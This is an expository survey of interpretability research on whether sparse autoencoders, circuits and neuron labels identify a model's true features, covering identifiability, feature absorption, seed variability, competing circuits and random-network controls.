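Tests on known variables come closer to showing which units a model uses internally. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Chaudhary and Geiger compared SAE features directly with neurons and found the features worse at disentangling geographic data. In such a test, changing a city's country in the model's activations should change answers about the country but not about the city's other attributes. However, the model may not store the country as a separate variable, so a poor score could also mean that no clean unit exists.

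We can know the true features only in a model built by hand, and the builder's choices can then decide whether neurons or learned features do better. For example, if a layer has two neurons and the builder plants one feature along each, the neurons are exactly the true features. If the two features often occur together, an SAE may learn a spare element for the combination, because the sparsity penalty can favour one combined element over two separate ones. That element is then active in place of the two true features, which the neurons still represent separately.

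If both planted features are rotated by 45 degrees, so that each neuron responds to both, and the features rarely occur together, an SAE with two elements can recover each one. Learned features do better in this version for reasons as artificial as those that favored neurons in the other version. A benchmark of planted features should therefore vary the angle between the features and the neurons and how often the features occur together, and report the result for each setting.

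## Can different sets of features explain the same model equally well?

Someone who builds a model by hand knows its true features, but we have to infer those of a trained model, and two quite different lists of features may fit the evidence equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would determine its value. For example, if we observe only the sum of two numbers, the sum is identifiable but the two numbers are not.

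### Rotating a Gaussian

Take pictures of discs that vary in size, z₁, and brightness, z₂, and let these be independent standard Gaussian variables. Their joint density is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) e^(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2),

which depends only on the distance from the origin. A rotation R doesn't change that distance, so Rz has the same distribution as z. Rotating by 45 degrees, for example, gives

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2,

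which are again independent standard Gaussians. Any program that draws the pictures from size and brightness has a twin that takes u and v, works out size and brightness from them and draws the same pictures. However many pictures we collect, they fit both programs equally well.

Other distributions have the same problem if we allow curved axes. We can stretch each of several independent continuous latents until it is Gaussian, rotate the results, and undo the stretching. The new variables have the same distribution as the old ones, but each new variable depends on several old ones. Locatello and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in 2019. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites it to argue that methods such as concept activation vectors and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) cannot identify a network's concepts without further information or assumptions.

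One such assumption is sparsity. If size and brightness were usually zero and rarely both nonzero, and the activations depended on them linearly, nearly all the activations would lie along two straight lines. Those lines are the axes we want, because we can describe each point on them with one number, while any rotated pair of axes would require two.

Data from several environments can also help. Suppose that in a second collection of pictures the variance of brightness is 4 instead of 1. Size and brightness are still independent there, but u and v now have a correlation of −0.6. If we assume that the true latents are independent in both collections, we can rule out u and v. The second collection would not help if both variances had changed by the same factor. Interventions are more direct. Turning up the lamp changes only brightness, and the resulting change in both u and v reveals the direction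 of brightness. But we have to know that the lamp changed only one latent.

Besides studying samples, interpretability researchers can run the network on any input, set any activation and read every weight. *Dead Salmons* describes this as a better position than most sciences are in. If the next layer uses size but not brightness, researchers can see this in its weights even when the distribution of activations doesn't show it.

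The weights of an MLP block show exactly which directions its neurons read, but in Llama there are far too many of these directions to form a basis, and the weights don't show how to group them into concepts.

### Features that go missing

Sparse autoencoders rely on sparsity to fix the axes, and this works less well when one feature implies another. Let a and b be perpendicular directions of length 1, and suppose that b never occurs without a. The network therefore produces only two kinds of activation, a and a + b. Two dictionaries of the same size reconstruct both perfectly:

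| Dictionary | Total strength for a | Total strength for a + b |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| a and (a + b)/√2 | 1 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

An SAE with the usual penalty on total strength has a lower loss with the second dictionary, even though the network's features are a and b. Replacing that penalty with a limit on the number of active elements doesn't fix the problem, because the second dictionary represents a + b with one element, while the first uses two.

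In the second dictionary, the element for a is inactive whenever b is present. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues call this effect "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption* (2024). They trained an SAE with four elements on synthetic data with four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only with another, one element learned their merged direction, and the element for the more general feature stopped firing when both were present.

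They found the same pattern in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. One of its elements seemed to detect words that start with S, but it didn't fire on "short". Another element, which responds to forms of the word "short", fired instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to a "starts with S" probe as the first element's was, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of the probe's direction. Removing this element had a large effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. The effect was no longer significant when the researchers first deleted the "starts with S" part of the element's direction.

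Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that others had published. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a single element to detect something such as deceptive behaviour, because the element may work on nearly all test cases and fail on a few that have nothing obvious in common.

However, the example works only if a and b always have the same strength. Rebuilding a + 3b from the merged dictionary would take 3(a + b) − 2a, and an SAE cannot use negative strengths. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) assumes that strengths vary freely and that the more specific feature can be stronger than the general one. Under these assumptions, it proves that a large enough dictionary, trained with the right sparsity, learns when both the general and the specific features are active, if those features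 are common enough in the data.

Even then, the directions are not unique. Since

a + b = 1.5a + (b − 0.5a),

a dictionary of a and b − 0.5a (rescaled to length 1) has its elements active on exactly the same inputs as a dictionary of a and b. Someone who only reads which elements are active would notice no difference, but someone who steered the model with the second element would also push it away from a.

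Which assumption is more realistic probably depends on the feature. A word either starts with S or it doesn't, so that feature's strength may not vary much, which would make absorption likely. The sentiment of a review comes in degrees, so its strength may vary more.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

A larger dictionary often divides a feature of a smaller one into several narrower features, which is called feature splitting. Chanin and colleagues found one element for tokens that start with a capital L and another for tokens that start with a lowercase l. This kind of splitting does little harm, because both elements are easy to recognise and together cover the whole concept.

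Larger dictionaries do more than split the features in smaller ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this by moving elements from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some elements improved the smaller SAE's reconstructions, so they carried information that it lacked. Others made the reconstructions worse because they duplicated elements that were already there, and had to replace those elements instead of being added alongside them.

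Some of the duplicates were similar to several elements of the smaller SAE, which suggests that they were combinations of those elements. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six elements, one for each colour and each shape, and represent a blue square with two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine, one for each combination, and represent the blue square with only one. The larger dictionary is sparser, but it has no element for "blue".

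To see whether real dictionaries contain such combinations, they trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. It split an element for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They conclude that no dictionary size gives the correct list of features, and recommend trying several sizes to see which suits the task. But a direction can be split into meaningful parts even if the model doesn't treat it as a combination. The model might well use the whole direction to look up facts about Einstein, and we could only find out by experimenting on the model.

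### The same data with another seed

SAEs of the same size can also differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random initialization. They matched the elements of the two SAEs one to one, making the matches as similar as possible, and counted an element as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its match's. SAEs with about 33,000 elements for Pythia 160M shared only 42% of their elements, and SAEs with about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

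They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. About 35% of the elements in one SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these had good descriptions, so a single training run misses many features that people could understand. The older design, which penalises total activation strength, gave more stable results than top-k SAEs.

Insufficient training may explain part of this variation. Paulo and Belrose found that longer training increased the overlap. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of elements had a close match after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Its reconstructions were already nearly as good as those of the fully trained SAE, so good reconstruction is poor evidence that the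 features are reproducible.

Rotated axes may explain another part of the variation between training runs. Ghosh and colleagues describe work by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the unstable features carry little of the information needed for reconstruction or prediction. They also found that these features lie in small subspaces that recur from one run to the next. Different runs may therefore produce the same subspace with different axes.

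### The case for stable features

Peng and colleagues disagree that the features are mostly arbitrary. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K features from a fixed list, or dictionary, which is a form of the linear representation hypothesis. They also assume that every set of K features occurs together at a wide enough range of strengths, and that the features' directions don't overlap too much. Under these assumptions, they prove that no other dictionary can describe all the activations exactly with fewer than K active elements. A dictionary with fewer elements in total would sometimes need at least 2K of them at once.

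They explain why with the example of a person who sees a tree by a sidewalk from the window every day. A single word for the combination, "sidewalktree", would be efficient until the person saw a tree alone and had to call it a sidewalktree without a sidewalk. If features occur in enough different combinations, merging them is no longer worthwhile.

Real dictionaries are too small to include every feature, and their reconstructions are only approximate. Peng and colleagues therefore also prove that a small dictionary still recovers the most common features, so larger dictionaries should keep many of the features of smaller ones. The researchers trained SAEs with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 elements on two models that turn texts into vectors, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-element dictionary had a match in every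 larger one.

They also found a case in which a general feature disappeared and came back. As the SAEs' dictionaries grew, the SAEs first got worse at detecting words that start with "a", then improved at the largest sizes. When the researchers allowed the smaller SAEs as many active elements as the largest, this dip no longer occurred. Some splitting and absorption may therefore come from allowing too few active elements.

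| Study | What differed between the SAEs | Share of features matched |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia 160M | random seed | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | random seed | 30% |
| Ghosh and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B | 50 million or 500 million training tokens | 29% |
| Peng and colleagues, embedding models | 4,096 elements or any larger size | about 70% |
| Peng and colleagues, embedding models | training texts | 26–59% |

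These results can be reconciled because common features seem to be fairly stable across training runs, while rare ones depend much more on the run. A dictionary with 4,096 elements mostly contains common features. Paulo and Belrose found that the elements shared by all their SAEs tended to be those that fire most often, and that larger dictionaries, which have more room for rare features, overlapped less.

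But 70% probably overstates how many features are exactly the same. Peng and colleagues count two directions as matching if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, and the merged direction (a + b)/√2 has a similarity of 0.707 with both a and b. An absorbed feature could therefore count as a match for the feature it replaced. When the researchers compared activations instead of directions, 60% of features in one model and 66% in the other had a match in every larger dictionary. We also don't know whether the result carries over from embedding models to the inner layers of a language model that generates text.

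### Competing circuits

People who agree on the features can still disagree about what the network does with them. *Dead Salmons* gives a minimal example. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two units A and B, and its output is 1 if either unit is 1. If we zero only one unit, the output still equals X, so the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} are all perfectly faithful. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't settle the disagreement, because {A} and {B} are the same size and the network is symmetric between them.

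Two further experiments resolve the ambiguity. If we set A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit {B} predicts 0 because it leaves A out. The circuit {A} likewise fails when we set B to 1, so {A, B} is the only circuit that is always right. Adding experiments can only shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly, but in a large network we don't know in advance which experiments will separate the remaining candidates.

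Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the candidate explanations for networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer on every input with the rest of the network removed. They then interpreted the neurons as logic gates and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

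They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network with interchange interventions, which swap in activations from other inputs. They tested two algorithms for XOR and found that both fitted the network, with 159 placements in total that passed every test. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000.

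These totals probably exaggerate the disagreement. For example, a neuron that adds the two inputs has the values 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the four possible inputs. If we count anything above 0.5 as "on", the neuron is an OR gate, and if we count only values above 1.5, it is an AND gate. Both labels fit because the method only allows gates with two output values. If it allowed the label "sum", one label would be enough. Many of the 85 circuits must also overlap heavily, since they all come from the same six hidden neurons.

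When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations for each gate fell as gates were added, up to about four. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Language models learn a great many tasks at once, which may likewise reduce the number of explanations, but nobody can enumerate their circuits to check.

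### Matching an algorithm to any network

Researchers looking for an algorithm inside a network usually assume that each of the algorithm's variables lies along some direction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) dropped that assumption in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Instead of a rotation, they allowed any invertible function that translates a layer's activations into the algorithm's variables and back. They proved that, under fairly weak conditions, such a function exists for any algorithm and any network that solve the same task.

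The proof relies on each input producing a different pattern of activations, so a flexible enough function can identify the input from its activations and look up the value that each variable should have. After an interchange intervention, the function only has to return some pattern from which the later layers will produce the answer that the algorithm requires. The match with the algorithm then comes from the function, and the network could be computing the answer in any way.

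The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a function from limited data, or that it would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained flexible functions on Pythia models. They used sentences like those about John and Mary, and an algorithm that works out the recipient from the order of the names. On test sentences, the interventions produced the predicted answer 100% of the time in models with random weights, which cannot do the task and so cannot be using the algorithm to do it.

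Linear functions gave more sensible results. In the Pythia model with 410 million weights, a linear function came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained. More complex functions succeeded earlier in training, and the most complex one succeeded from the start. The simplicity of the function needed for a match therefore seems informative, much like the gap between a probe's performance on real labels and on random ones.

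However, we have no theory of how simple the function should be. Allowing only linear functions would miss codes such as onion representations, in which small recurrent networks use a vector's length to mark positions in a sequence, but if we allow any function at all, every algorithm fits the network. A sensible minimum is to report how the result changes with the complexity of the function, and to check that the unmodified network can do the task.

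### Dead salmon and random transformers

*Dead Salmons* is named after a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the task. The researchers had tested so many small regions that some showed a response by chance, and they deliberately did not correct for this.

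A network with random weights can serve as a control, because it has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with randomised weights. A language model described a sample of the features, then used each description to predict which tokens in other passages would activate the feature. In many settings, its predictions were about as accurate for the random networks as for the trained ones.

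In random networks, the features tended to fire on one token or a few, while in trained networks they responded to a wider variety of tokens in later layers. A feature that fires on every "file" is easy to describe, and it can exist without any training because each token enters the network as its own fixed vector. When Heap and colleagues instead gave a token a new random vector each time it occurred, the scores fell to about chance. The SAEs may therefore have described the random networks correctly, but it would be a mistake to treat a high score as evidence of something the model has learned. The scores differed more clearly between trained and random networks in the smallest models, which fits the earlier finding that shuffling a one-layer transformer's weights produced many features that nobody could explain.

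*Dead Salmons* turns the comparison into a statistical test. One applies the same method to the real network and to B random ones, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a useful test need not take much computation. The researchers used 100 random networks to test probes for the sentiment of film reviews in BERT. The probes did better than chance at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained network from the random ones at any layer. For parts of speech, it could distinguish them only at the middle layers. The other layers may still encode parts of speech, because the words themselves carry much of this information.

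Such a test can show that a finding depends on training, but it can't distinguish between two findings that both depend on it. In the network with two copies of its input, the circuits {A} and {B} would both look much better than a circuit in a random network.

### Do neurons avoid the problem?

Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of a given model is the same for every researcher, whatever seed or dictionary size they use. However, the competing circuits in the XOR network were made of neurons, so having a fixed set of units doesn't determine which of them matter or what algorithm they carry out.

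What to call the features is also unsettled. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron in a chest X-ray model that is labelled "lung opacity" but responds to hospital-specific markings. The paper treats labelling as machine learning in reverse. Training searches for a network that fits a human concept, while labelling searches a list of concepts for the one that best fits a neuron on a sample of images.

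This lets them calculate how far the sample can mislead us. If we judge m concepts on n images by how often each agrees with the neuron, then with probability 1 − δ every measured accuracy is within

r = √(ln(2m/δ) / (2n))

of its true value. For 1,000 concepts, 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, r is 0.023, so the concept we choose is at most 4.6 percentage points worse than the best on the list. Other measures need more data when a concept is rare. For AUC, one divides r by √(ρ(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the share of images that contain the concept. If that share is one in 1,000, the error bound becomes 0.73, which is useless for a score between 0 and 1.

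Accuracy has a different weakness: we can measure it precisely, but it can be high even when a concept accounts for few of a neuron's firings. In one of Yan and colleagues' simulations, the neuron fires on 5% of images, the concept appears in 0.1%, and the neuron fires on 90% of the images that contain the concept. The concept accounts for less than 2% of the neuron's firings, yet it agrees with the neuron on 95.08% of images, compared with 95% for a label that never applied to anything.

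Yan and colleagues also resample the images many times and repeat the labelling. This gives each neuron a set of concepts that contains the right one with a chosen probability, which shows the uncertainty that a single label leaves out. But the guarantee covers only images from the same source and concepts on the list.

The choice of vocabulary also affects whether a neuron seems to have one meaning. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as the set of inputs it applies to. On this definition, the inputs that activate a neuron are always a concept, though perhaps one without a name. Suppose one unit fires for tigers and cars, and two others also fire for tigers. Asking which units cover tigers will turn up all three, but "tigers" does not describe what the first unit detects. Zhang and colleagues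 conclude that whether a unit is polysemantic depends on which concepts people have words for. The definition also makes concepts depend on the data. For example, "professor" and "man" apply to the same set of people in the biased biographies used to train the profession classifier, so they count as one concept there.

Two labels can also agree on every ordinary input and still describe different functions. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) shows that image classifiers use the absence of concepts as well as their presence. For example, a setter's features might raise the value of a neuron for Irish setters, while a spaniel's snout lowers it. The labels "setter" and "setter without a spaniel's snout" would then fit equally well on every photograph of a single dog, and the images that activate the neuron most would contain no spaniels to suggest the longer label.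 Hesse and colleagues instead look for images that minimize the neuron's value before the nonlinearity turns negative values into zero. For this neuron, those images would show a spaniel's snout.
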